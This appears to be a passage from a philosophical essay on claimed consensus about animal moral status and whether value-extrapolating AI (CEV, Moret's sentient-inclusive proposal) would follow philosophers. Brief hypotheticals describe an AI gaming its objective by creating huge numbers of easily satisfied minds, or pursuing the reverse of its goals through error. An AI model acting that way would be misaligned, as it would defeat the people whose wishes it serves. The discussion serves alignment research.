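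Rights may protect people better. If it is wrong to push one man off a bridge to save five others, it is surely wrong to kill people to make room for ants, even if the ants had more welfare in total. Sebo thinks utilitarians should usually respect rights in practice too, because societies that do so tend to produce more welfare in the long run.

But if ants have rights too, we violate them all the time by driving and ploughing fields. Regan can avoid this conclusion if ants aren't subjects of a life, and Kagan can say that an ant's rights are very easily overridden. Rights may forbid us to kill people for the sake of ants, but they don't settle how much a government should spend on each. They are even less help with Sebo's original question about which populations to create. If people chose to have fewer children and leave more land to insects, they wouldn't violate anyone's rights, so a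 philosopher who thinks this would be a mistake needs some other reason.

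## How a consensus among philosophers is claimed and checked

People who say that philosophers agree about animals usually cite a book, describe what most publications conclude, point to a declaration, or report a survey. Each can be good evidence, but often for a much weaker claim than the one it is cited to support.

### Citing a book

Moret told Dearnaley that contemporary philosophers universally accept sentience as sufficient for moral patienthood, citing *Rethinking Moral Status* (2021), edited by Clarke, Zohny and Savulescu. He said the contributors assume this throughout and that the book refers readers to the arguments for it. In his paper, he had cited the same book for the weaker claim that the view is widely accepted.

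If the contributors to a scholarly book rely on a claim without defending it, and the editors let them, people who work on moral status probably don't find it very controversial. That is some support for Moret, but it is little evidence of what philosophers who work on other topics think, and there are exceptions, such as Carruthers. Moret allowed for occasional dissenters, so his claim is that nearly everyone agrees, and a citation can't show how many people agree.

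The editors' introduction, *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, is more guarded. Clarke and Savulescu (2021) write that people usually grant animals some moral status, but that only "a few of us" grant any to insects, arachnids and crustaceans. This doesn't contradict Moret, because someone who denies that ants have moral status may think that ants feel nothing. But it suggests that few people already accept the conclusion about ants that worried Dearnaley.

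The introduction's remarks on equality are evidence against premise 2. Clarke and Savulescu write that it is "usually agreed" that humans have a higher moral status than other animals. They add in a note that a few scholars seem to assume that full moral status is the only level. They discuss Singer and Regan in a section on revisionary approaches, as philosophers who want to overturn what most of us assume. The assumption they call almost universally accepted is that no being could have a higher status than an ordinary adult human. They also write that hardly anyone in Western liberal societies now challenges the equal status of ordinary adult humans.

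Clarke and colleagues don't make clear who usually agrees that humans rank higher. They may mean people in general, since they describe this ranking as part of common-sense morality, which the book is meant to re-examine. They give no count, so their "usually" is an impression, as Moret's "universally" was.

The contributors also had no common position to defend. According to its abstract, the book is a forum for exploring different responses, such as changing what full moral status requires or giving up the sharp line between full and partial status. In his chapter on suffering, McMahan concludes that an animal's pain matters somewhat less than the same pain in a person. The book Moret cited therefore contains an argument against equal consideration of interests, the principle his proposal would apply.

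### Counting publications

Another way to look for a consensus is to ask what most published work concludes. Hopster (2022) writes in *Science and Speciesism* that a minority of ethicists, including Williams and Kagan, have explicitly defended speciesism or some version of it. He also thinks that many more people now acknowledge that other species matter morally. Schwitzgebel and colleagues made a similar statement about philosophers who write on factory-farmed meat.

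These writers know the literature well, but they described it without counting, and no one seems to have published a proper count. Hopster does cite a Google graph of how often the word "speciesism" appears in books, which shows a steady rise that was faster during the 1980s and around 2010. But the graph doesn't distinguish between authors who condemn speciesism and authors who defend it, such as Cohen, who called it "essential for right conduct".

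A real count would be difficult. Most ethicists have never published anything about speciesism, so even if few have explicitly defended it, that doesn't mean the rest reject it. Some authors are also hard to classify. Hopster lists Kagan among the defenders, although Kagan bases moral status on mental capacities and denies that most of us are speciesists. Hopster treats McMahan as an opponent of speciesism whose reasoning resembles Singer's. Counting all critics of speciesism together would put Singer and McMahan on the same side, even though they disagree about whether equal pains matter equally.

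The result would also depend on which journals we included. Hopster reports that environmental ethicists have been much less willing than animal ethicists to criticise conservation policies as speciesist. Environmental ethicists typically think that the diversity of species matters in itself. Some would accept killing animals of an invasive species to save an endangered one, which animal ethicists are likely to oppose. A count of only animal ethics journals would miss much of this disagreement.

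Researchers could avoid some of these problems by taking a random sample of articles from ethics journals and recording separately what each author says about sentience, equal interests and equal individuals. They should count each author only once, so that a few prolific writers don't dominate the total. But they would still be counting only people who chose to write about the subject.

### Who chooses to write about animals

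Someone who thinks a hen's suffering hardly matters is unlikely to spend years writing about hens. We should therefore expect specialists in animal ethics to care more about animals than other philosophers do, even if the field's arguments never changed anyone's mind.

Some invented numbers illustrate how large this effect could be. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 philosophers accept equal consideration of interests, and that a quarter of these 200 write about animals, compared with one in 20 of the other 800. Then 50 specialists accept the principle and 40 don't, so a view that a fifth of philosophers hold is the majority view among specialists. If the 50 each publish three articles and the 40 each publish one, 150 of the 190 articles, or nearly 80%, are by people who accept the principle.

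A similar selection effect probably exists in the philosophy of religion. In the first PhilPapers survey, in 2009, about 15% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with more than 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion. Few atheists would take this difference as strong evidence that God exists, because religious people are more likely to choose the subject.

Selection doesn't make the specialists wrong. They have usually thought about the objections longer than anyone else, and some changed their minds because of what they read. The classroom experiments on meat also suggest that studying a subject can affect opinions. But a majority in the journals would look the same whether the arguments had persuaded its members or they had agreed all along. Researchers could test this by asking students for their opinions before they choose a specialism and again ten years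 later.

Selection can also hide opposition. Philosophers who find equal consideration obviously mistaken may not bother to reply to it, just as few astronomers write articles against astrology. This is less likely now that philosophers as prominent as Kagan have written books on the question, but we can't infer that those who stay silent have been convinced.

### The Montreal Declaration

On 4 October 2022, several hundred academics published the Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation. Martin Gibert, Valéry Giroux and François Jaquet initiated it. All three were members of GRÉEA, a Montreal research group on environmental and animal ethics, and editors at the online journal L’Amorce (2022), which published the text. The signatories declare that animal exploitation is "unjust and morally indefensible" insofar as it involves unnecessary violence and harm. They call for work towards closing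 slaughterhouses, banning fishing and developing plant-based food systems.

Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Mammals, birds, fish and many invertebrates are sentient, so they have interests.
2. Farming, fishing and similar practices seriously harm those interests.
3. We could avoid these harms.
4. The interests of animals count as much as the comparable interests of humans.

Therefore animal exploitation is unjust.

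The fourth step is equal consideration of interests. The signatories write that "mere membership of a biological group" can't justify unequal consideration or treatment when everything else is equal. They add that the interests of more intelligent individuals "matter no more than the equivalent interests of the less intelligent". However, they accept that some sophisticated mental abilities "give rise to particular interests", which may justify particular treatment. Singer says something similar about people who can plan for the future.

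The declaration doesn't imply that each individual has equal weight. Someone could sign it and still save a person before a hen, because the person has more to lose. Its reference to "many invertebrates" doesn't commit anyone to believing that ants are sentient. The conclusion doesn't even require equal consideration, since people who believe in a moral hierarchy can accept it.

Gary Francione, a law professor at Rutgers University, refused to sign the declaration partly because he thought the text was too weak. In Abolitionist Approach's *Why I Did Not Sign the Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation*, he objects that the signatories recognise a sentient being's interest in not suffering, but not a morally significant interest in continuing to live. He offered to sign if they added a paragraph describing sentient animals as full moral persons. That would have brought the declaration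 closer to giving each individual equal weight, but the published text contains no such paragraph. Francione thinks some signatories reject the idea in their own work, and that the drafters kept the wording ambiguous so vegans and non-vegans could all sign.

Julian Friedland, an ethicist in Denver, refused to endorse the text because he thought it went too far. In *Avoiding Anthropomoralism*, he argues that we should apply equal consideration only when comparing the experiences of persons, who are aware of themselves and can deliberately invest in their own futures. He compares banning fishing to treating a mouse's death in a spring trap as equivalent to hanging a human being.

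The signatories could reply that they equate only equivalent interests, and that a person who is hanged loses plans and relationships that a mouse never had. They could defend the fishing ban without comparing a fish's death to a person's, by saying a fish's interest in not suffering outweighs most people's interest in eating fish. This wouldn't satisfy Friedland, who thinks giving up fish is praiseworthy but not a duty. But he and Francione both agree that beings that can feel pain deserve some consideration, so neither refusal is evidence against premise 1.

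### How the organisers collected signatures

GRÉEA's *Launch of the Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation* (2022) announced more than 400 signatories. L'Amorce's *Signatories of the Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation* (2022) names 473 as of the day before the launch. The total later reached almost 550, from about 40 countries, according to GRÉEA's *Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation* (2022). *The Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation* (2022), by the advocacy group Animal Ethics, calls this a remarkable number of people, especially since they all specialise in ethics or political theory.

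The 473 people on the list also include professors of psychology, human geography and literature, as well as doctoral students. More than 50 have a job title or affiliation that mentions animals. That count leaves out some of the best-known writers on the subject, such as Singer, who is listed as a professor of bioethics.

The organisers didn't invite a random sample of philosophers. Friedland says they sent confidential invitations to philosophers who were concerned for sentient beings, and that he received one for that reason. Hundreds of people had already signed when he received his. Francione says the organisers invited him several times. GRÉEA's website also let any researcher in moral or political philosophy sign, but it had no list for people who disagreed.

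The organisers announced how many people signed the declaration but not how many they invited or how many said no, so we can't tell what share of philosophers support it. If they had asked 600 randomly chosen moral philosophers and 550 had signed, that would be strong evidence of a consensus. If 550 signed out of 10,000 who saw the text, support could still be widespread, because some people never sign declarations, but the signatures alone wouldn't show it.

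The 2020 PhilPapers survey shows that a minority of philosophers could easily produce this many signatures. If all the philosophers PhilPapers invited supported veganism at the same rate as those who answered, about 1,400 would accept or lean towards it, more than twice the number of people who signed the declaration.

We also can't infer a philosopher's view from whether they signed. Kagan and Korsgaard weren't among the first 473 signatories, although Kagan considers our treatment of animals a moral horror and Korsgaard thinks that animals are ends in themselves. McMahan did sign, despite the argument in his essay on suffering. He may have decided, sensibly, that the demand to end animal exploitation mattered more than one sentence about equivalent interests. We therefore can't count every signature as a vote for equal consideration.

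The declaration shows that philosophers from different traditions, not just a handful of utilitarians, and some of them very prominent, were willing to condemn animal exploitation publicly. That is significant, even if we don't know how large a part of the profession they represent.

### How well philosophers know their colleagues' views

A survey is better suited to measuring agreement, because the organisers decide whom to ask before they know the answers. They can also report how many people declined and include those who disagree. But the 2020 PhilPapers survey had no question about equal consideration, so estimates of how many philosophers accept it rely on indirect evidence and the impressions of people who know the field.

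In 2009, PhilPapers tested how accurate such impressions are. Alongside its first survey, which had 30 questions, it ran a Metasurvey that asked people to predict what percentage of philosophers would choose each answer. David Bourget and David Chalmers, who ran both, reported the results in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014). The 727 participants' predictions were off by an average of 15 percentage points. If 60% of philosophers accepted some view, a typical prediction might be 45% or 75%.

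Those predictions were only slightly better than guesses. Someone who knew nothing about philosophers and assumed that every answer to a question was equally popular would have been wrong by 19 points on average. The participants' average error was only about a fifth smaller, despite what they had learned from conferences, journals and colleagues.

None of the 30 questions was about animals, so the error might be different here. It could be smaller for a question on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether a dog's agony matters at all, or larger if the people with the strongest impressions spend most of their time among animal ethicists.

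An error of 15 points matters much more for some claims than others. If a well-informed philosopher estimates that 95% of colleagues accept that sentience is enough for moral consideration, and the estimate is 15 points too high, the true figure is still 80%. If the same philosopher estimates that 60% accept equal consideration of interests, the same error would make the true figure 45%, a minority. Because 15 points is only an average, some estimates will be much further off.

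Impressions also become less reliable as people repeat them, and the repetition adds no evidence. Moret had at least read the literature he was describing, while Dearnaley was passing on what he had heard from others.

The table lists each method's results so far for each claim that philosophers are said to agree on. Impressions of the literature are labelled as impressions because they don't come from a count.

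| Claim | Citation (*Rethinking Moral Status*) | Publications | Declaration (Montreal) | Surveys of philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient beings count morally | Some support: Clarke and Savulescu say that people usually grant animals some status | No count; Hopster's impression is that acceptance has grown | Several hundred supporters, share of philosophers unknown | No direct evidence |
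| Equal interests count equally | Evidence against agreement: the editors treat a higher status for humans as the usual view, and McMahan argues for one | No count; Hopster's impression is that few ethicists explicitly defend speciesism | In the text, but at least one signatory has argued against it | No direct evidence; answers about eating meat count moderately against a consensus |
| Each individual counts equally | Evidence against agreement: the editors say that humans usually rank above animals | No evidence | Not in the text | No evidence |

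## Whether an AI extrapolating human values would follow philosophers

Even if a survey found that nine in ten philosophers accept equal consideration of interests, a powerful AI would act on that result only if its design gave philosophers' agreement some weight. According to Premise 5, an AI that extrapolates human values would adopt what philosophers agree on. Whether this is true depends on how the extrapolation works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to study how to make a superintelligent AI safe, made the best-known proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Under this proposal, usually called CEV, the AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had reflected further.

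### What the AI would work out

Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

The AI would make changes like this to a detailed model of each person's mind, while leaving the actual person alone. It would ask what people would want if they:

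1. knew more,
2. thought faster, and so noticed better solutions,
3. were more like the people they wish they were, and
4. had grown up further together, arguing with and learning from one another.

The third change matters most for animals. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A version of Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the plan is not part of Fred's volition. The AI rejects it by Fred's own standards, without needing a moral theory.

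The AI then looks for wishes that people's extrapolated selves strongly agree on and that few of them strongly oppose. A person's wish counts for less if the AI can't predict it reliably, if it conflicts with the person's other wishes, or if their present self couldn't understand it. The strength of a preference matters as well as the number of people who share it. Yudkowsky says a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused preference of 60%.

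He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on a website that explained ideas about AI, describes what an AI should do when people still disagree after extrapolation. If nearly everyone wants to avoid being killed by a rogue AI but people want different pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and leave the toppings alone. If people agree on nothing even after extrapolation, the designers have probably defined extrapolation badly and should think again.

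The same rule would apply to moral theories. If some people's extrapolated selves favoured equal consideration and other people's favoured a hierarchy, the AI would have no mandate to impose either. It could still act on conclusions that both groups reach, for example that nobody should keep hens in cages.

### Why the base contains only humans

The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose wishes the AI starts from. In CEV, it consists of all living humans. But Yudkowsky said people might one day regard keeping chimpanzees in cages as a terrible crime. He also thought humanity's extrapolated wishes could add chimpanzees to the base in a later round, since CEV was only meant to be a starting point that people could replace.

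Arbital gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out at the start. One is that we could be wrong about how much they matter. If we ought to include them, and nearly everyone would think so on reflection, our extrapolated selves can add them later. But if we include them from the start and that turns out to be a mistake, we may not be able to undo it.

Another reason is that caring about an animal's welfare is different from giving it a say. An animal's extrapolated wishes might be very strange. In Arbital's example, the animals outvote the humans and choose a world in which they rule like gods over other animals that suffer.

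Another reason is fairness between people. Including animals in the extrapolation base would give people who care about them what they want before any negotiation began. According to Arbital, those people should instead use some of their own influence to protect animals. Living people are also an obvious group to agree on, because they could support, permit or oppose the project.

Arbital admits that the first two reasons would also justify including only the people who build the AI. The builders could be wrong to include everyone else, and other people's extrapolated wishes might be horrible. The case for a human base therefore rests mostly on fairness and on avoiding a fight over who controls the AI. But Arbital also includes babies and people who have never heard of AI, though they can't join such a fight. It says that ignoring powerless living people would be unkind, that they will be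 present in the future, and that their relatives might object to leaving them out. Hens will also be present in the future, and some people would object to leaving them out.

### Philosophers as members of the base

PhilPapers invited 7,685 philosophers to its 2020 survey, about one for every million people alive. As members of the base, they would hardly affect the result. To balance an opposing wish held by 1% of humanity, each philosopher's wish would have to be about 10,000 times as strong as each opponent's. PhilPapers did not invite every philosopher, but even ten times as many would be a tiny group.

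People who care strongly about animals far outnumber philosophers, and Arbital expects them to succeed in protecting animals. It relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal for handling disagreement between moral theories, in which each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament. Delegates can use most of their limited influence on the issues they care about most. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so a small group that strongly opposed such harm should be able to prevent it.

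That doesn't mean a small group could put insects before people. Suppose that in a group of 1,000, 100 people want to stop farmers from caging hens, with a strength of 8 each, and 600 want cheap eggs, with a strength of 1 each. If we add these up, the hens' supporters win by 800 to 600. They would win more easily if the AI could supply cheap eggs without cages. Now suppose ten people want to replace humanity with ants and the other 990 want to stay alive, all with a strength of 8. The ten lose by 7,920 to 80. Neither Yudkowsky nor Arbital gives a formula like this, but Yudkowsky's rule that preventing something should need less agreement than doing it would make it even harder for the ten to win.

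The parliament has one weakness that could help an extreme minority. In Bostrom's original version, failed negotiations lead to a lottery in which anyone might become dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that a group whose aims everyone else finds terrible could use this to demand concessions. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital article, Yudkowsky agrees and gives the example of 1% of people who want to create a hell for everyone else. If this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the 1% can demand all the world's resources in return for not creating it.

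People who would replace humanity with ants would be in a similar position. But if only one person in a million held this view, they would get only about a ten-thousandth of the resources by the same reasoning. Yudkowsky concludes that negotiations shouldn't start from such a lottery.

Philosophers could have much more influence if other people came to agree with them. The AI would model how people's views develop as they talk to each other, and a good argument could spread from a few philosophers to nearly everyone. The result would then depend on whether the argument persuades people, not on how many philosophers accepted it first.

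### Philosophers as a preview of humanity's conclusions

Someone could therefore defend premise 5 by saying that philosophers have already done some of the thinking that the AI would have everyone do:

1. Philosophers who study the treatment of animals have considered many of the arguments that everyone would consider in an extrapolation.
2. Considering these arguments led them to accept equal consideration of interests.
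3. The same arguments would lead other people to the same conclusion.

Therefore what these philosophers believe now is a preview of what humanity would want.

The first step is partly true, since most people have never read Singer or Kagan. But our extrapolated selves would also know things that no philosopher knows, such as whether ants feel pain, and they would presumably be less affected by the order in which they heard the arguments. Today's philosophers may show us an early stage of reflection, and further reflection could change people's views.

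The second step has less support. Nobody has shown that most specialists accept equal consideration, and some who do may have accepted it before they studied the subject. Kagan and McMahan have thought about these arguments for decades and reject the principle. If extrapolating human values led to the views philosophers hold now, the result would be disagreement about equal consideration but much wider agreement that animals' suffering matters.

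The third step depends on where other people start. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), the psychologist Matti Wilks and colleagues asked adults and children aged five to nine whom to save in a series of emergencies. Almost all the adults chose to save one human rather than 100 dogs or 100 pigs. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most children chose to save ten pigs rather than one human. Wilks and colleagues concluded that people probably learn from their society to think that humans are far more important than animals.

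Adults elsewhere also seem to put humans first. The Moral Machine experiment (2018) collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. One of the strongest preferences was for sparing humans over animals. The participants chose to visit a website, so they weren't a representative sample. Still, so much agreement between countries would be surprising if only one culture favoured humans.

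These studies were about saving lives, and Singer would usually save the human too, so the reasons people give are more informative. In *Humans First* (2022), Lucius Caviola and colleagues tested whether adults favour humans because of humans' mental abilities. Most participants still put humans first when the researchers described the animals as having equal or more advanced abilities. This counts against Kagan's claim that most of us favour persons rather than humans. Many participants also thought that members of any species should put their own kind first, which is close to Nozick's principle.

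The French survey by Espinosa and Treich suggests that people are more generous to animals when asked about welfare. Someone can want animal welfare to count as much as human welfare and still save one human rather than 100 pigs, either because they think death is worse for the human or because they haven't noticed a conflict between the two answers.

An extrapolating AI would have to work out whether people would still favour humans after reflection. People might drop the preference if they saw that they had learned it from their society, but they also learn from their society that slavery is wrong, and few would give up that belief on discovering where it came from. Yudkowsky's test for Fred's hatred is whether Fred himself wants to be free of it. By that test, someone who thinks that favouring humans is a prejudice would give it up, while someone who agrees with Williams that it is a proper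 part of human life would keep it, without making a factual mistake that the AI could correct.

The classroom experiments on meat changed many students' opinions quickly, but they are weak evidence of what the students would believe after years of hearing both sides.

### Whether reflection makes people agree

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines a broader version of the third step: whether most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good, and be motivated to act on it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-term future, thinks this is unlikely even in fairly good conditions.

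People already agree about a lot, including the value of health and wealth, but Forethought points out that these are useful for almost any goal. A hedonist and someone who cares about satisfying desires will both want to cure diseases. But if they could create whatever lives they liked, the hedonist might choose lives of constant bliss with few desires, which the other might think a terrible waste.

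Similarly, Singer and Kagan can both campaign against cages now, although they disagree about how much a hen's pain counts. That disagreement could matter enormously once all the cages were gone and people had to decide how to share a galaxy among humans, hens and insects.

Forethought also thinks people look more alike than they are because they have reflected so little. Two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. Superintelligent advisers would let people reflect much further, and each person might choose an adviser who shares their starting assumptions.

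Past moral progress gives some reason for hope, since many countries have abolished slavery and given women equal rights. One explanation is that people became wiser, but Forethought suggests that people may instead adopt the values of powerful countries, or values that suit an industrial economy. Neither process necessarily leads to the truth. The groups who gained rights also campaigned for themselves. Chickens can't do that, so the forces that ended slavery may do little for them. Factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills over 70 billion land animals a year.

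Where reflection leads also depends on what morality is. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, reflection might lead people towards them. Forethought thinks these facts would probably seem strange to us, and that many people would refuse to act on them or even avoid learning them. One such fact could be that insects deserve equal consideration. People might come to believe this but do little about it, as many already do with their belief that they should give more to charity.

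If there are no such facts, what is right for each person may depend on what they would want after ideal reflection. Forethought sees little reason to expect everyone to end up wanting the same thing, because people start with different intuitions and want to reflect in different ways. One person may keep a simple principle such as Singer's despite its shocking implications, while another may abandon it at the first one. Even two people who became utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which brains or machines produce them most efficiently.

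An AI following CEV would avoid some of these difficulties, because it wouldn't have to persuade anyone. It would act on what our extrapolated selves would want, even if our present selves would find that hard to accept. However, Yudkowsky also wants the AI to extrapolate people only in ways they would want. If most people don't want their more reflective selves to overrule them, the AI would have to take this into account. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, it would leave the question open.

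Forethought is more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want an improved version of today's world, while a few want to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The first group could have our galaxy and the second group all the others, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. People who care about insects could make a similar bargain and create vast numbers of happy insects far away. Their minority view would then have a huge influence without the insects displacing anyone.

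### Philosophers as experts

An AI could also treat philosophers as experts and adopt their conclusions directly. This is probably closest to what Dearnaley feared. We defer to experts on many other subjects. Someone who knows nothing about medicine would be foolish to overrule their doctor about a drug.

Singer made a case for moral expertise in "Moral Experts" (1972). He argued that moral philosophers have training in assessing arguments, understand moral concepts better than most people, and can think about moral questions full-time. It would be surprising if none of this made them better at answering those questions.

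Many philosophers are nevertheless uncomfortable with moral deference. Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Hills thinks that even if the friend is right, Eleanor lacks something important, because she doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong. She couldn't explain the reasons or work out whether they also apply to eating eggs.

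This objection is weaker when applied to an AI. If the only aim is to get the right answer, it may not matter much whether the AI understands the answer the way a good person should. An AI that could extrapolate everyone's wishes could presumably also read the philosophers' arguments.

A more serious problem is identifying the experts. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but as Sarah McGrath has argued, we have no way to check moral judgements without relying on other moral judgements. Someone who already accepts equal consideration will think Singer is the expert, and someone who rejects it will prefer Kagan. The experiments on the order of examples are also evidence against treating philosophers as moral experts.

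Yudkowsky considered giving more weight to wiser and kinder people but strongly disliked the idea, which he thought would amount to disenfranchising everyone else. Programmers who chose the wise people would be taking over the world by proxy. If the AI let people nominate themselves, it would get those who think most highly of their own wisdom. He thought even the best people might not be good enough, in which case the AI would have to extrapolate their wishes too, and it might as well do so for everyone.

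Humanity's extrapolated wishes could still include deferring to philosophers. Yudkowsky's design allows this, because people can replace the starting rules. But they would first have to agree that philosophers deserve deference, and the AI would then have to find out what philosophers agree on. If it read the literature carefully, it would find that they disagree about hierarchy. It could also correct for the fact that people who care about animals write most of the work on them, since an AI that can model eight billion minds is unlikely to confuse the number of articles supporting a view with the number of people who hold it.

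So premise 5 is false as a description of CEV. Philosophers could change the result by giving the AI's starting population a good argument, but their agreement alone would not change it. Premise 5 could be true of a cruder system, such as one that learned values mainly from academic writing and had no procedure for consulting anyone else.

### Moret's proposal to include all sentient beings

Insects could gain a lot of influence more directly if the AI extrapolated their wishes as well as ours. *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes that an AI fulfil what all sentient beings, including future ones, would agree they want after long reflection in better conditions. Moret includes any being with more than a negligible chance of being sentient. This covers almost all animals and perhaps some future computer programs ("digital minds").

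Moret compares animals under CEV to the people who would be left out if the AI's designers extrapolated only the wishes of men, or only those of the head of their company. Those whose wishes were extrapolated might turn out to care about everyone else, but he sees a serious risk that they wouldn't, and argues that nobody whose wishes were left out should have to take that risk. He thinks the risk is greater for animals because people tend to care less about beings that are less like them, and because humanity's record includes factory farming.

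The worst possibility is what Moret and others call an s-risk, a risk of far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. Humans might spread wildlife to other planets because they like nature, although many of the animals would lead miserable lives. They might also run detailed simulations in which digital minds suffer. Suffering on this scale would be easier to cause in digital minds than in humans, because anyone with enough computers could easily copy them and might not realise that they were suffering. He thinks the AI would almost certainly prevent this if it had to take account of the victims' own wishes.

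Dearnaley first objected that this reasoning is circular. The paper does assume that animals count, but the designers have to make some assumption. Moret points out that they must decide whose wishes to include before the AI can extrapolate anything, so they can't leave that decision to the AI. *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of Yudkowsky's proposal, likewise calls the proposal's choice of minds arbitrary and asks why it should include only humans.

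Yudkowsky's side can answer that a base of only humans is easier to correct. Humans can add animals later if they would want to on reflection, whereas animals already in the base might vote to stay there. This is a good answer if humans would reach the right view on reflection. Moret worries that they might not, and that the animals would then have no way to correct the mistake. Whether wrongly excluding animals seems worse than wrongly including them depends largely on how much we trust our own extrapolated selves.

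A second objection is that adopting the proposal would be undemocratic because most people would oppose it. Moret replies that everyone a decision affects has a claim to a say in it, and that the AI would affect animals enormously. He adds that people in earlier centuries might have left many powerless humans out of the base, and that we would now want them to have considered the moral reasons instead of what most people at the time found acceptable. That is a good reply to the charge that the proposal is undemocratic, but a hostile majority would still be a practical problem. Moret accepts that trying to include all sentient beings could provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off than under CEV.

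Another difficulty is that ants far outnumber humans. If each had one vote, humans would have about one vote in 2.5 million, even without counting other insects. The weighting that Moret described to Dearnaley would shrink the ants' share, but ants would still easily outweigh people if they had the welfare ranges that Rethink Priorities estimated for farmed insects.

The paper discusses the number of beings mainly in connection with digital minds. An AI that tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted could cheat by creating huge numbers of minds with very simple wishes. Moret proposes that only beings that already exist should have a say in which new beings the AI creates. They would know that the AI will also extrapolate the wishes of any new minds, and he thinks they would be wise enough not to create a flood of easily satisfied ones. But this protects people only if the existing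 majority wants to protect them, so it doesn't help if that majority consists of insects whose extrapolated wishes favour more insects.

Moret answers, as he did about dust mites, that extrapolation would change what they want. He expects their improved versions to have better-informed and more reasonable moral views, and finds it highly implausible that such views would favour killing everyone and replacing them. Wild predators raise a similar worry, since their extrapolated wishes might be violent. Moret replies that their victims would also be in the extrapolation base, and that no wish is stronger than the wish to escape extreme suffering.

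It is hard to know what extrapolating an ant's wishes would mean. Extrapolating a person's wishes depends on what that person thinks and what kind of person they want to be, and an ant presumably has no view about what kind of ant it would like to be. Yudkowsky noticed this problem even with human babies, whose wishes at six months might not lead towards becoming human adults. Moret replies that humans also lack the abilities needed to work out their extrapolated wishes, and that the AI would supply these abilities to both humans and ants.

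Extrapolating a human's wishes still differs from extrapolating an ant's, because the human's own ideals would guide the changes. Somebody else would have to choose what a wiser ant is like, and the ant's extrapolated wishes might then reflect that choice more than they reflect the ant. If the designers chose well, every ant might come to respect human life, but humans would largely be deciding the outcome.

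Moret claims only that we have strong pro-tanto reasons to prefer his proposal, which other reasons could outweigh. Besides the possible backlash, he worries about an AI that almost works. It might create vast numbers of digital minds because it values them, but fail to notice when they suffer. A programming error might even make it pursue the opposite of what sentient beings want, which would be worse if it had been designed to care about all of them. He therefore leaves open whether anyone should try to build the AI he proposes.

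### What developers ask of today's models

No one has built an AI that extrapolates humanity's wishes, and Arbital says nobody should attempt it with their first advanced AI because it would be far too difficult. AI companies instead write documents describing how they want their models to behave, then train the models to follow them.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes the welfare of non-human moral patients among the many things Claude should weigh, but gives no formula for comparing a hen's interests with a person's. Anthropic wants Claude's ethics to stay grounded in values and kinds of reflection that major strands of the human ethical tradition would endorse. This partly resembles extrapolation, since it takes into account how people's moral ideas could grow as well as what people think today.

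The constitution also tells Claude to keep to conventional behaviour even when its moral reasoning reaches unusual conclusions. If an argument conflicts seriously with values that most people share, Claude should suspect that the argument is flawed. An argument for replacing people with ants would clearly be in serious conflict with those values, however many philosophers had accepted its premises.

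OpenAI's Model Spec takes a different approach. The 2025 versions rank instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of businesses that use its models, then individual users' requests. On controversial moral questions, they generally ask the model to explain the main points of view fairly. A model following this guidance would describe both Singer's and Kagan's views to someone who asked about eating meat, and would not need to work out which one humanity would accept on reflection.

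In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues gave language models about 1,000 test items on speciesist statements, along with psychological tests that people had also taken. The models usually recognised speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. They expressed slightly less speciesism than people did when asked directly, but they were more likely than people to save one human rather than several animals.

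When the researchers described a human and an animal as having equal mental abilities, the models showed no preference for either, and they tended to favour an animal with greater abilities than the human. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models may give more weight to mental capacity than to species. That would make them closer to Kagan than to Singer, and unlike most of the people in Caviola's experiments. The models also readily justified harming farmed animals but refused to justify harming other animals. Kagan's theory doesn't explain that difference, since pigs are about as intelligent as dogs, but the models could easily have learned it from what people write about these animals.

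None of this tests premise 5, because the models weren't extrapolating anyone's wishes. A language model learns to predict text that people have already written, and its developers then train it to give the kinds of answers they want. It doesn't model, at either stage, what a farmer in Kenya or a philosopher in Oxford would want after learning more and arguing with each other for years. If Anthropic removed the words about non-human moral patients from its constitution and trained Claude again, Claude might give different answers about hens, even though humanity's extrapolated wishes would not have changed.
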